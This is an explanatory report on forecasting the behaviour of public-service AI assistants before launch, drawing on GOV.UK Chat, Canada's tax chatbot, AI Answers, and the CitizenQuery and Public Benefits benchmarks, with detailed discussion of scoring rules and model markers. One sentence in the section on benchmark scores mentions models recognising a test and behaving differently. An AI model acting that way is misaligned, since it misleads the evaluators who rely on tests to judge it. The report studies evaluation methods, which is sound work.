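# Forecasting how AI assistants will behave in public services before launch

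## What a forecast is and what it assumes

A government AI assistant answers citizens' questions about tax, benefits, visas or business rules. It runs on a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, which composes a new reply to every question. Many older government chatbots picked from replies that officials had written in advance, so an agency could read everything the chatbot might tell the public. Nobody can read every reply a language model might give, so the agency has to infer from tests how the assistant will behave once citizens use it.

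In late 2026, British citizens can use GOV.UK Chat in the government's mobile app. Americans can use America.gov, which the White House launched in September. Canadians can use a tax chatbot that the Canada Revenue Agency switched to generative AI in November 2025.

### From question to answer

The Government Digital Service, the British government's central digital team, published the workings of GOV.UK Chat in *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026). The system uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which software first finds official pages and the model then answers from them. Before citizens ask any questions, engineers filter GOV.UK's guidance to favour authoritative and current pages, drop any that contain personal information, and split the rest into sections that keep their headings.

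Suppose a citizen types "What is Pension Credit and would I get it?", a sample question from the British government's press release *Millions to get faster, easier access to government support* (2026). Pension Credit is a benefit for pensioners on low incomes. A first filter blocks inappropriate queries. A language model then acts as a router: it classifies the text as a greeting, a request for advice or a question that GOV.UK guidance can answer, and chooses from a fixed set of response strategies. If the wording is ambiguous, the assistant can ask the citizen to clarify. Semantic search matches the question to sections of guidance by meaning, so the citizen need not know the official term, and a re-ranking step moves more current and relevant kinds of document up the list. The model receives the best sections and standing instructions to answer only from them, in GOV.UK's style, and to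 cite the pages. If the guidance covers only part of the question, the model answers only that part. A second filter checks the draft, and the citizen gets the text with links to its sources.

Mistakes can enter at any of these points. The search may miss the right page, the router may misclassify a genuine question as a request for advice, and a filter may block a good answer. The page may also be wrong. In *GOV.UK has entered the chat* (2025), the Government Digital Service told departments that its assistant "can only be as good as the content published on GOV.UK". Designs also differ. Canada's AI Answers, which the Canada.ca Experience Office (2025) tested on the public three times, searches for and downloads pages when a question is asked, because government web content changes so often. Testing only the language model therefore leaves out much of what determines the answer.

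### Three levels of behaviour

The first level is the answer, that is, whether the assistant replies at all and whether the reply is right, incomplete or wrong. An assistant that refuses every hard question can score well on accuracy, so accuracy should be reported alongside the answer rate. The Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports that GOV.UK Chat answered 88% of the questions within its remit and that 90% of answers were rated accurate. If the 90% covers only answered questions, GOV.UK Chat accurately answered about 79% of all the questions within its remit (0.88 × 0.90).

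The second level is the course of the conversation. A citizen may leave out a fact, and when the assistant asks for it, the citizen may or may not supply it. Later questions also build on earlier replies. In the Canadian trials, some users never answered the clarifying questions, apparently because they did not scroll down to see them. Follow-up questions in the same session were 2% more likely to produce errors.

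The third level is what the citizen does next, whether that is claiming the benefit, filing the return, ringing the helpline or giving up. Evidence at this level is thin and mostly self-reported. In the second Canadian trial, 11% of the users who marked an answer as helpful added that it had saved them a call, and 10% that it had saved them a visit. These figures don't show whether what they did instead was correct. Cohn (2026), in *IRS chatbot results may be wrong*, warns that a wrong answer from the chat tools of the US tax agency, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), could lead a taxpayer to file a wrong return.

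### Forecasts, scores, assessments and monitoring

A forecast is a statement, made before launch, of how often an assistant will do something in real use, and it can be checked afterwards. An example is "In the first three months, fewer than 3% of answers about Pension Credit will misstate who qualifies, as benefits specialists judge a random sample of 1,000." This specifies the behaviour, the period, the rate and the way of counting. "The assistant will be reliable" is not a forecast because it specifies none of these. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI made forecasts of this kind in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), where they predicted how often new ChatGPT models would misbehave. They fixed their measuring procedure before they looked at the real-world results, then ran the same procedure on real conversations and compared the results with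 their predictions.

A benchmark score is a result on a fixed set of questions. In *The CitizenQuery Benchmark*, Majithia, Shinde and colleagues (2026) had a language model write 22,066 question-and-answer pairs from pages of GOV.UK, and used them to compare eleven models. They generated nine pairs per page, so a topic's weight depends on how many pages cover it, not how many people ask about it. Such a score can rank models, but using it to make a claim about real use requires an argument that connects the two. Williams and colleagues give three reasons why that argument often fails for the tests that AI companies run before release: the tests cover too few situations, test writers often pick questions because they are hard, and models sometimes recognise a test and behave differently.

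In an impact assessment, an agency describes whom a system could harm, how badly, and what safeguards would limit the damage. The agency can complete the assessment without committing to any number.

Monitoring counts what the assistant does after launch. Without it nobody can find out whether a forecast was right, and agencies do not always have it. The US Treasury's inspector general for tax judged the IRS's data on its chatbots' performance unreliable (Bramwell 2026, *Are IRS Chatbots Really Helping Taxpayers?*). The Canada Revenue Agency (CRA) said that tests before release suggested an accuracy of "approximately 90%" for its new chatbot, but that it could not precisely determine the number of correct answers in use without reviewing all the transcripts (Nardi 2025, *The CRA spent $18M on 'Charlie,' a new tax information chatbot*, National Post). A random sample would be enough for a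 good estimate. If experts marked 1,000 randomly chosen transcripts and found 90% correct, the margin of error would be about two percentage points. The agency would have to draw the sample promptly, because it keeps users' questions only temporarily, according to its page *CRA's online chat services*.

### Direction and calibration

Williams and colleagues score forecasts in two ways. Directional accuracy is the share of behaviours for which the forecast correctly predicted a rise or a fall compared with the previous system. Calibration is how close the predicted rates came to the rates observed later. They divide the larger rate by the smaller, so a perfect forecast scores 1 and a forecast of double or half the observed rate scores 2.

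Imagine an agency that replaces an old assistant with a new one and forecasts three behaviours, each counted per 10,000 questions:

| Behaviour | Old assistant | Forecast for the new one | Observed after launch | Direction | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| States a wrong deadline | 40 | 20 | 30 | right | 1.5 |
| Refuses a question it could answer | 800 | 1,000 | 1,200 | right | 1.2 |
| Links to the wrong page | 100 | 110 | 90 | wrong | 1.2 |

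Directional accuracy is two out of three. The forecast for wrong links missed the direction, even though it was better calibrated than the forecast for deadlines, which got the direction right. The rate of wrong links hardly changed, so a small error was enough to put the forecast on the wrong side of the old rate. Williams and colleagues limit this problem by reporting directional accuracy only for behaviours whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

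It also matters which rate the agency predicts. If it forecasts 90% correct answers and gets 85%, its accuracy forecast was too high by a factor of only 1.06, but wrong answers are 1.5 times as common as it forecast.

### The five premises

An agency that publishes "approximately 90%" from its tests has not yet made a forecast. Readers make one for themselves when they conclude that the assistant will be right about 90% of the time with the public. That conclusion rests on five premises:

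1. The test questions resemble the questions that citizens will ask.
2. The marking agrees with the rules that actually apply.
3. Testers converse and act as citizens do.
4. The average speaks for particular groups of users and for rare cases.
5. The system and the rules stay as they were during the test.

Citizens may ask questions that testers did not expect. Nardi reports that the older version of Canada's tax chatbot logged nearly 180,000 interactions as "chit chat" in 2024, and that in 2025 it received hundreds of thousands of questions about individual taxes in the months before the April filing deadline. A test list that officials compile in autumn from their most-read pages would contain no chit-chat and might cover the wrong mix of taxes.

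The second premise is easy to overlook. Whether an answer is "correct" is partly the marker's decision, though the word sounds like a fact about the answer. The Government Digital Service rates an answer accurate only if it meets all the standards of published content, so the answers it rates "inaccurate" often deal with some parts of a question and miss others. In the second Canadian trial, the evaluators put accuracy at 95% but gave their top mark, for fully correct and useful answers, to 80.5%, and either figure could have been reported as the main result. The standard used for marking can also be wrong. During the third trial, one Canadian department discovered that its web page gave outdated instructions for submitting forms. A marker who compares answers with the official page will pass an answer that repeats such a mistake, and a citizen who follows it will send the form to the wrong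 place.

The Canada Revenue Agency asks users of its chatbot to write in complete sentences, keep to one topic, avoid slang, and ask "When are individual taxes due?" instead of "When are taxes due?" Officials who test an assistant probably write like that anyway, but someone worried about a debt may not, and may also leave out the one circumstance the answer depends on.

Average accuracy can hide poor results for a small group of users. In the first Canadian trial, 8.4% of questions were in languages other than English and French, and accuracy was lower for them. A hypothetical assistant that is right half the time for 8% of its users and 93.5% of the time for everyone else is right 90% of the time overall. Rare failures are even harder to detect. If an assistant gives a dangerous answer once in 10,000 questions, a test of 1,000 questions has roughly a one-in-ten chance of including at least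 one, while a service that takes a million questions a year will produce about a hundred.

The fifth premise can fail within days. At launch America.gov stated that Joe Biden had won the 2020 election, but it later began to decline some political questions, as Scribner (2026) reports in *Everything to know about America.gov, Trump's new AI website*. The Government Digital Service built GOV.UK Chat to allow a change of underlying model when a better one appears. Majithia and colleagues warn that their answer key will go out of date as British policy changes. People may also change how they use the service. OpenAI cautions in *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) that past conversations may not match what users do with a more capable model. Early users of GOV.UK Chat found it more capable than they had expected of a government chatbot, according to the Government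 Digital Service's *Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app* (2026), and people who expect more may well ask harder questions.

When a premise fails, the forecast can be too pessimistic or too optimistic. Test questions harder than real ones make the score too low, while lenient marking makes it too high, and the two errors can offset each other. Williams and colleagues saw errors from separate sources partly cancel in their own forecasts. A forecast that comes true is therefore some evidence for the five premises together, but weak evidence for any one of them.

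### What is particular to public administration

A shop whose assistant gives bad answers loses customers, and the loss appears in its accounts. Tax offices get no such signal. François Boileau, Canada's Taxpayers' Ombudsperson, said that for many taxpayers, dealing with the Canadian agency is necessary and often urgent, not voluntary (reported by the news site 华侨网 in *不可置信，稅務局竟給納稅人提供錯誤信息*, 2026). A citizen can ask a commercial assistant about Pension Credit, but only the state pays it. Heavy use of an official assistant is therefore poor evidence that its answers are good.

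Many of the questions concern legal entitlements. A pensioner who meets the conditions for Pension Credit has a right to the money, but according to the British press release, retirees often fail to claim what is theirs because they do not know about it or find the process daunting. If an assistant wrongly tells such a person that they do not qualify, they will probably not apply, so they will have no refusal letter and no decision to appeal against.

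The answer also comes with official authority, which gives people a reason to rely on it, though the law may not protect them when they do. The Canadian tax agency's chatbot carries the notice "Use this information at your own risk". The country's auditor general found that the agency's telephone staff got most individual tax questions wrong. The tax lawyer David Rotfleisch then said that people who misfile on such advice have no legal recourse, though they can appeal the interest and fees, as The Canadian Press reported in *Get bad advice from the Canada Revenue Agency?* (2025). The law firm Gowling WLG also saw the audit as challenging the assumption that taxpayers are protected when they rely on the agency's advice in good faith. Both were discussing the telephone service, but the chatbot's notice suggests that its users may not be protected either.

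Citizens may never discover the error. Majithia and colleagues call the consequences of misinformation in this field "likely invisible", which makes complaints and user ratings a weaker check on any forecast. Over the three Canadian trials, measured accuracy rose from 94% to 95% to 96.7%, while positive feedback fell from 88% to 77% to 65%. The topics changed between trials, and the Experience Office notes that those in the third were more complex, so the results are not directly comparable. Still, an official who saw only the ratings would have concluded that the assistant was getting worse.

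## Scores on prepared questions

A prepared question set is a fixed list of questions with agreed answers or marking points. Testers put each question to the assistant, mark the replies and add up a score. This costs little and doesn't require members of the public to take part, and engineers can rerun the list after every change to see whether the assistant has improved. Whether the score also predicts how the assistant will do with the public depends on where the questions came from and how the testers marked the replies.

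### How researchers built CitizenQuery-UK

Majithia and colleagues, who work at the Open Data Institute in London, NASA and American universities, published CitizenQuery-UK, a set of questions and answers, in February 2026. They copied the text of 2,781 GOV.UK pages, covering all 16 topics on the site's home page. They gave the pages to Qwen 2.5 72B, a language model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and told it to play an ordinary UK resident. For each question, the model generated a persona with an age group, education, occupation, digital skill, region and income. It then wrote a question this person might ask and answered it using only the page's text.

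Language models tend to write stiff questions full of keywords, while people who seek advice online are wordier and vaguer. Majithia and colleagues therefore modelled the style on posts in public forums, mainly Reddit, and put examples in the instructions. In one example, a teenager aged 15 years and 9 months asks whether supervised driving lessons can start at 16.

After cleaning, the set had 22,066 pairs of questions and answers. Three people checked the same 100 pairs twice. Majithia and colleagues give no error rate for that sample, and even if all 100 pairs were sound, up to 3% of the whole set, or about 660 pairs, could still be faulty. One of the three example pairs they print has an employer whose persona is under 18, and its answer is muddled. It tells the employer, who needs help to fund a tax refund, that the money typically takes three weeks, "but it can take up to 10 days" with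 bank details.

### Marking claim by claim

A long answer is often partly right, so Majithia and colleagues split each answer into single claims and check each one. They adapted this method from FActScore, which Sewon Min and colleagues published in 2023. The original method checks the claims against a reference text such as a Wikipedia article. GOV.UK pages are hard to use this way because they set out different conditions for different readers, and the marker would have to work out which ones apply. CitizenQuery-UK instead uses the answer that Qwen wrote as the reference.

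A small classifier first sets aside replies that decline to answer. A second model, Llama 3.1 8B, then splits both the expected answer and the reply into claims and checks which of the reply's claims the expected answer supports.

Take the teenager's question, and suppose that the expected answer contains four facts: people can apply for a provisional licence at 15 years and 9 months, they cannot drive a car on public roads before 17, there is an exception under certain disability rules, and they can ride some mopeds at 16. An assistant replies with these four claims:

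| Claim in the reply | Supported by the expected answer? | True? |
|---|---|---|
| You can apply for a provisional licence now | yes | yes |
| You must be 17 to drive a car on the road | yes | yes |
| You must be able to read a number plate from 20 metres | no | yes |
| At 16 you can drive if a parent sits beside you | no | no |

Precision is the share of the reply's claims that the expected answer supports, here 2/4. Recall is the number of supported claims divided by the number of expected facts, with a ceiling of 1, here also 2/4. The final score, F1@K, is the harmonic mean of the two: 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), or 0.5. (K is the number of expected facts.)

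If the assistant drops the last claim, which could lead the teenager to break the law, precision rises to 2/3 and the score to 0.57, the same score it would get by dropping the true claim about number plates instead. The rule treats a true statement that isn't in the expected answer the same as a falsehood, and gives every claim equal weight. Recall also counts supported claims without checking which facts they cover, so a reply that stated one correct fact in four different ways could get full marks.

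### What the eleven models scored

Majithia and colleagues put 7,355 of the questions to seven models and a sample of 500 to four ChatGPT models. These were the results when the models saw no sample answers first:

| Model | Mean score | Median score | Standard deviation | Declined to answer | Claims beyond the expected number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.18 | 0.4% | 16.6 |
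| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.22 | 0.2% | 6.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.23 | 0.7% | 8.4 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.25 | 0.0% | 6.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.23 | 0.8% | 5.4 |
| ChatGPT 5.2 | 0.81 | 0.96 | 0.33 | 0.2% | 14.2 |
| ChatGPT o3 | 0.81 | 0.96 | 0.33 | 0.2% | 14.0 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.31 | 0.2% | 11.8 |
| ChatGPT 4.1 | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.32 | 0.6% | 7.5 |
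| ChatGPT 4o | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.32 | 0.4% | 8.5 |
| Kimi K2 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.27 | 1.4% | 5.7 |

AI companies have since released stronger models, so the score levels are out of date, but the spread is still instructive. ChatGPT 5.2 and o3 have the highest medians but only middling means, because a minority of their answers scored very badly. The published quartile range and median imply that at least three quarters of ChatGPT 5.2's answers scored 0.86 or more. For the mean to be 0.81, the worst quarter must have averaged below 0.5. Most of the answers were nearly perfect and some were nearly useless, but an agency that saw only the mean might expect them all to be slightly flawed.

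The models almost never declined to answer. The classifier wrongly flagged about one valid answer in 150 as a refusal, and only Kimi K2 had a refusal rate clearly above that. The models also wrote far more than the expected answers contained, and the scores for the longest replies look too generous. For Claude Haiku 4.5 to reach its median of 0.92, the expected answer must support at least 86% of the claims in the reply. Suppose an expected answer of about 80 words contains ten facts. A typical reply from Claude would then make about 27 claims, and those ten facts would have to support 23 of them. This check is rough because it mixes a median with an average, but assuming twenty facts gives much the same result. Either the replies repeated themselves, as Majithia and colleagues noticed in very long ones, or the marker accepted claims that were not in the expected answer.

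The model that marked the answers was also one of the models tested, and Majithia and colleagues warn that it may have favoured its own answers. They compared a sample of 100 outputs with human judgement and report strong agreement, but they give no figure for the marking of claims. Without one, readers cannot correct the scores for marker error.

Small changes in the instructions also changed the results. When the prompt included three sample questions with answers, six of the eleven mean scores fell and five rose. Llama 3.1 8B dropped from third place to eighth, and Kimi K2 rose from last to seventh. An agency writes its own standing instructions, so a model's rank here may not be the same for the agency's assistant.

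### Questions that the pages can answer

Qwen was instructed to write questions about "definite information only" and to answer them using only the page, so every question in CitizenQuery-UK has an answer on GOV.UK. A model that never admits it lacks an answer loses no marks on such a test, though this habit might harm people whose questions the guidance does not cover.

Users often ask questions that no page answers. In the second trial of Canada's AI Answers, the Canada.ca Experience Office counted 462 questions about AI Answers itself, and staff did not write a page that the assistant could use to answer them until after the trial. Qwen wrote each of its questions from a single page, but some real questions need information from more than one. One user wrote that the tax agency paid their refunds by direct deposit but their Old Age Security pension still came by cheque, although they had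 already told officials about the deposit arrangement. The message contains no question, and answering it requires knowing that the two programmes do not share bank details.

CitizenQuery-UK also makes the task easier because its published instructions give the models under test the persona's age, income, region and education along with the question. A public assistant would have to ask for any of these details it needed.

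Other features of the test make it harder than real use. The models answered from memory, whereas a government assistant normally has official pages to work from. Majithia and colleagues leave tests with search to future work. Nobody can tell from the scores whether they overstate or understate accuracy in real use, so an agency that quoted 0.87 as its expected accuracy would be guessing.

### The Canada Revenue Agency's chatbot

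The Canada Revenue Agency avoided some of these difficulties by testing the chatbot it was about to offer, but its case is harder to judge because so little is known about the tests.

The agency introduced the chatbot, Charlie, in 2020. The original version gave scripted answers, according to the news site CFJC Today (2025). In December 2025 the agency told Parliament that Charlie's measured "accuracy threshold" had at one time been 70%. The phrase is ambiguous because a threshold is usually a pass mark, not a result. Nardi took it to mean that Charlie gave the agency's testers inaccurate responses 30% of the time.

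An outside test had produced a much lower figure. For *Canada Revenue Agency Contact Centres* (2025), the Office of the Auditor General of Canada asked Charlie six questions, two each on individual taxes, benefits and business taxes. Charlie answered two correctly, and other publicly available AI tools answered five correctly. With so few questions, Charlie's result is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere between about 4% and 78%. If Charlie and the other tools were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap this large in the other tools' favour about one time in eight.

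The choice of questions also mattered. Karen Hogan, the auditor general, told members of Parliament that Charlie held only general information on personal income tax and so had trouble with business questions, according to openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #10 for Public Accounts in the 45th Parliament*. Charlie would probably have scored higher on general questions about personal income tax. But a business owner using the chatbot on the agency's website would have met the same gap, so the auditors' questions were a fair test of what such a user would get.

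The auditors tested the older, scripted Charlie, so their result neither confirms nor refutes the "approximately 90%" that the Canada Revenue Agency reported from pre-release tests of the generative version. Nardi dates that release to November 2025. However, *Standing Committee on Public Accounts (PACP)* (2025), the agency's briefing for a parliamentary hearing that October, describes a generative "beta" that had already answered over 1.5 million questions between April and August. By this account, the November change expanded an existing chatbot from 6,000 web pages to more than 18,000. It is unclear which version scored 90%, and a score from the smaller version would be weak evidence of how well the chatbot answers the business questions that the agency later said it could handle.

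The agency's statement, as Nardi reports it, omits the number of questions, who wrote them and how the answers were marked. The number matters because a score of 90% on 100 questions is compatible with a true rate between about 83% and 94%, even if the questions were a perfect sample of what citizens ask. At that time the agency also could not confirm the figure in actual use.

The Canada Revenue Agency (CRA) gave no accuracy figure for its chatbot in its statements from the 2026 tax season. In April it described the chatbot's information as "reliable" to the broadcaster Global News (2026). In May, *Canadians experience improved service delivery and responsiveness from the CRA* (2026) reported 445,000 chat sessions between 23 February and 30 April, in which users could find answers to more than 657,000 questions. If the chatbot was right 90% of the time, about 66,000 of those questions got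 a wrong answer. If it was right 80% of the time, about 131,000 did.

### The same staff, two sets of questions

The audit also contains a rare direct comparison between prepared questions and real ones, though for human staff. Between February and May 2025 the auditors rang the agency's contact centres 167 times with general tax questions of their own. They also listened to 153 recordings of real calls, 51 in each area, and judged the accuracy of the answers. The agents' accuracy was as follows:

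| Area | Auditors' prepared questions | Real callers' general questions | Real callers' questions about their own accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual taxes | 17% | 50% | 93% |
| Benefits | 56% | 89% | 98% |
| Business taxes | 54% | 80% | 71% |

Using the first column to forecast the second would have put the three areas in the right order, with benefits best and individual taxes worst, but it would have overestimated the error rates by 26 to 33 percentage points. For benefits, the forecast error rate would have been 44%, four times the observed 11%.

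The second column is based on very few calls, since only about a fifth of the recordings involved general questions. The percentages are consistent with 4 correct answers out of 8, 8 out of 9 and 8 out of 10. Still, all three differences are in the same direction, and the mix of questions could explain why. Real callers' general questions included requests for the contact details of other parts of the agency, while the auditors asked only about tax. The auditors used at most five questions in their calls, so one or two difficult ones could have lowered the 17% considerably.

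Ministers objected that the sample was too small, but a sample's precision depends on how many calls are in it and hardly at all on how many were left out. Wayne Long, the secretary of state responsible for the agency, told the House of Commons Standing Committee on Public Accounts (*Evidence*, 2025) that he would trust the agency's 100,000 checked calls over the auditors' 167. In February 2026, François-Philippe Champagne, the finance minister, contrasted 50 calls with the 32 million that the agency receives each year (*Evidence*, 2026). With about 50 calls, the margin of error around 17% runs from roughly 9% to 30%, well below the 90% that both men cited for the agency's own checks.

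Champagne had better support for his claim that the auditors reached similar figures when they used the agency's method. The agency's checks cover all kinds of calls, and about 80% of these concern the caller's own account. The auditors also found high accuracy on account calls about individual taxes and benefits, though not on those about business taxes. But this is the wrong comparison for a forecast about the chatbot, which answers only general questions, according to the Canada Revenue Agency. The fairest human benchmark would be the agents' accuracy on general questions from real callers, but the audit's estimate of that comes from only 27 calls.

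### How the marking rule moves the score

The Office of the Auditor General of Canada also re-marked a sample of 51 calls that the agency's evaluators had judged. The evaluators had passed every business tax call as accurate and complete, but the auditors found that 90% were accurate and 50% were complete. Of the individual tax calls, the evaluators had passed 87%, while the auditors found 84% accurate and 74% complete. One evaluator had passed a call after checking a single response, although the agent's other responses were wrong.

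Incomplete answers can do as much harm as false ones. A caller who learns the correct rate of a tax credit but not the deadline for claiming it may lose the money. Agents answered the auditors' own benefits questions accurately 56% of the time but completely only 33% of the time, so a forecast of accuracy alone would miss much of what callers failed to learn.

AI Answers shows the same effect in an assistant, with questions from real users. In the first trial, experts working with the Canada.ca Experience Office found 94% of answers accurate, but only 66% fully correct and useful. The other 28% had no outright error but fell short in some way. If each of those earned half a mark, the score would be 80%. Between the first and second trials, accuracy rose by one point, while the share of fully correct and useful answers rose by more than 14 points, so how much an assistant appears to have improved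 also depends on the scoring rule.

Some answers are correct but hard to use. In the third trial, evaluators complained most often that links led to a general topic page instead of the page where the user could act. A marker who checks only the facts would pass such an answer, even though a citizen looking for a form might give up. Lisa Fast, an architect who worked on AI Answers, describes a more detailed method in which experts score each sentence of an answer and software applies their scores to similar later answers. This makes it easier to see which part of an answer failed, but someone still has to decide how many weak sentences an acceptable answer may contain.

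Two figures of 90% can't be compared without knowing the scoring rule behind each. GOV.UK Chat's 90% counts only answers that meet all the government's content standards, while the Canadian chatbot's 90% might count every answer that contains no error, or something else. Comparisons over time have the same problem. The Canada Revenue Agency put its telephone agents' accuracy at 94% for the year to March 2025 and at 92% for the following year, in its *Update on contact centres for the 2026 tax-filing season* (2026). In between, according to CFJC Today's *It's the first tax season since the CRA revamped its services* (2026), the agency had "rejigged standards for accuracy". The agents may have got slightly worse or improved under a stricter rule.

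## Simulated benefit claimants and model markers

Most prepared question sets record one reply to each question, so they cannot show whether an assistant would ask for a missing fact or use it well. To test this without recruiting people, testers have a second language model, called a simulated user, play the citizen in a conversation with the assistant. This produces far more text than experts can read, so testers often have a third model, called a model marker, grade the conversations. Errors by either added model change the score, even if the assistant behaves the same.

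*Public Benefits Bench* (2026) uses all three models. Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI models, built the test with the Center for Civic Futures, which funds experiments with new technology in public services. It covers the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), which helps tens of millions of Americans on low incomes buy food. States run the programme, and ten of them delegate it to counties or districts, so a family that qualifies in one state may not qualify in another.

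### How a simulated conversation runs

The test has 459 questions, covering all 50 states, Guam and the Virgin Islands. Each comes with background information for the simulated claimant and a list of points that a good answer should contain, which SNAP policy experts validated. There are 2,931 points in all, or between six and seven per question. The published scores come from a random subset of 230 questions. A conversation runs as follows:

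1. GPT-5.5, which plays the claimant, receives the question and the background information. It opens with the question alone, for example "Does a one-time work bonus affect SNAP eligibility in Indiana?"
2. The model under test replies. It may search the web first, and it may ask the claimant something, such as how large the bonus was.
3. The claimant answers from the background information or asks a further question, and the two models continue to take turns.
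4. Claude Opus 4.7, the marker, receives the whole conversation and the experts' list, and passes or fails the model on each point.
5. The score is the number of points passed, divided by the number of points on all the lists.

A score of 70% therefore does not mean that 70% of claimants would get a correct answer. A model can lose a point by stating something false or by leaving out a useful warning. In its summary of the test's first version, Vals AI nevertheless wrote that people "still get incorrect answers nearly 30% of the time" from a model that scored 71.7%. The share of answers that pass every point could be much lower than the score. If a model had an independent 77% chance of passing each of six points, about one answer in five would pass all six. Points in the same answer probably tend to pass or fail together, which would raise that share, but Vals AI does not report how many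 answers pass every point.

### What conversation and search added

Vals AI ran twelve models in four conditions, with and without web search and with and without conversation. In the conditions without conversation, the model gave a single reply to the opening question. The average scores were:

| | No web search | Web search |
|---|---|---|
| Single reply | 28.2% | 32.7% |
| Conversation | 52.7% | 58.4% |

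Conversation alone added 24.5 points, and search alone added 4.5. Search lowered the scores of two models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.1 Fast, with or without conversation. Running more searches did not reliably raise scores. With both conversation and search, Kimi K2.6 made about 58 searches per question and scored 56.6%, while Claude Opus 4.8 made about 19 and scored 68.1%, the highest score of the twelve models.

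The models' ranking also changed. Gemini 3.5 Flash came first when it had to answer in a single reply without search, but seventh with both tools, while MiniMax-M3 rose from seventh to second. An agency that chose a model by testing single replies might therefore choose badly for a conversational service.

Vals AI has since tested newer models with both tools. On 12 October 2026 Claude Opus 5 led with 76.93%, and it was still first on the company's page *Vals Public Sector* in November. It averaged 30 minutes per test on its own turns, including searches. Few claimants would wait that long, so an agency would have to make the model work faster and retest it at that speed.

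None of the models had an agency's internal manuals, and Vals AI leaves tests with trusted official documents to future research. The scores describe general-purpose models that claimants might consult on their own. A state's own assistant, with access to the manuals, could score considerably higher.

Average scores were lowest for questions about denials of benefits (41.2%), fraud (41.5%), citizenship and immigration status (51.7%) and termination of benefits (52.7%). The highest average, 86.1%, was for certification periods, which are how long a state approves a household for benefits. Vals AI concludes from this spread of more than 40 points that the topic predicts difficulty far better than the stage of the claim, where the averages span about 20 points. But the test set has only three questions about denials, six about fraud and two about certification periods, and averages over so few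 questions can be extreme by chance. Among the four topics with at least 20 questions, the averages range only from 54.8% for income to 60.3% for the payment card.

An agency would learn more from the experts' explanation of why the models failed. Models did badly when the answer depended on a local office's procedures, such as how to rebook a missed interview, because offices often do not publish those procedures. Models also had trouble combining several rules, such as those on household members, deductions and state income limits, and keeping up with recent changes in the law. Officials can check in advance how often their own claimants ask these kinds of questions. They cannot estimate this from the test, because California and New York supply a disproportionate share of its questions and immigration is underrepresented.

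### A claimant who knows the answer

Vals AI publishes one conversation along with the instructions for its simulated claimant. The claimant asks how long unused benefits stay on a SNAP payment card in Missouri after eligibility ends. Vals AI describes the background information as covering the person's circumstances, but in this sample it contains no personal facts. Its five items are all points that the answer should include, such as the notice period before the state removes benefits, a warning against keeping large balances because of theft, and Missouri's rule that benefits expire 274 days after the state issues them, whether or not the person uses the card.

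The simulated claimant thus already had the answer as a list, and could keep asking until every item had come up. This could help the model under test, because a real person who has never heard of the notice period will not ask about it.

The conversation contains no clear case of such help. In its first reply, the model explained that states may count the 274 days either from the last use of the card or from each deposit, and that they must give 30 days' notice. The claimant then asked which method Missouri used and how the notice would arrive. Both questions match items on the hidden list, but someone who had only read the reply could also have asked them. The claimant never revealed Missouri's rule or asked about the danger of large balances. It invented two deposit dates and asked when each deposit would expire. It also put five groups of questions into one message, including whether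 a declined transaction counts as activity, which is more thorough than most people would be.

The model passed three of five checks. It could not establish which method Missouri used because the state's policy memos are behind a password. It told the claimant this and advised them to assume the stricter method and spend the money within nine months of each deposit. A person who followed this advice would lose nothing, even though the model did not supply one of the facts on the list. The score does not reflect this because every check has the same weight. In a future version, Vals AI plans to classify questions by what is at stake.

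The hidden points make the 24.5-point gain hard to interpret, although one conversation is not enough to tell how much they raised the scores. Conversation can raise a score in at least three ways. The model may learn a fact that changes the answer, which is the benefit an agency hopes for. It may cover more of the experts' points because it writes several replies instead of one. Or the claimant's questions may steer it towards those points. Only the third depends on the claimant having seen the answer, but the average does not separate the three effects.

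Vals AI could separate the effect of the extra replies from the effect of the hints by running the same questions with two other claimants. One would know only personal facts, such as income and household size. The other would know nothing and ask only "Is there anything else I should know?" If the second claimant produced most of the gain, the extra replies would explain it. If the gain disappeared when the claimant no longer had the answer points, the hints would explain it. Comparing the simulated claimant with real people, as researchers have done with other simulated users, would then show whether the claimant's manner also matters.

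The test's results also changed between versions, which is another reason for caution. In the first version, from June 2026, conversation added only 7.6 points for the same twelve models. In the current version, v1.1, it adds 24.5, although Vals AI names the same claimant and the same marker for both. Most of the difference comes from the single replies, whose average fell from about 41% to 28%, while the average for conversations without search rose from about 49% to 53%. Vals AI describes both versions but does not explain the change. Search alone added 6.9 points in the first version, almost as much as conversation, but in the current version conversation adds more than five times as much as search.

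Vals AI chose GPT-5.5 to play the claimant because it followed its instructions with 99.89% fidelity. But if those instructions contain the answer, even a model that follows them perfectly is unlike a person who needs help.

### Correcting for the marker's errors

Before it chose a marker, Vals AI had SNAP experts grade 20 answers from GPT-5.5 and compared four candidate models with them. Claude Opus 4.7 agreed with the experts on 80.6% of 124 points. The weakest candidates agreed on 79.0%, a difference of two points on the list, so the choice hardly mattered. The published breakdown for Claude Opus 4.7 adds up to 122:

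| | Experts passed | Experts failed |
|---|---|---|
| Marker passed | 67 | 7 |
| Marker failed | 15 | 33 |

The marker disagreed with the experts on 22 of the 122 points. It passed 74 points (61%) and the experts passed 82 (67%), a difference of only 8, because the points it wrongly passed partly offset those it wrongly failed.

A formula can remove the average effect of such mistakes. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends one that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect medical test. It needs two rates. The true-pass rate is the share of points the marker passes among those that experts would pass, here 67 ÷ 82, or 81.7%. The false-pass rate is the share it passes among those that experts would fail, here 7 ÷ 40, or 17.5%. The formula is:

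corrected pass rate = (observed pass rate − false-pass rate) ÷ (true-pass rate − false-pass rate)

For Claude Opus 4.8, which scored 68.1% with both tools, this gives (0.681 − 0.175) ÷ (0.817 − 0.175), or about 79%.

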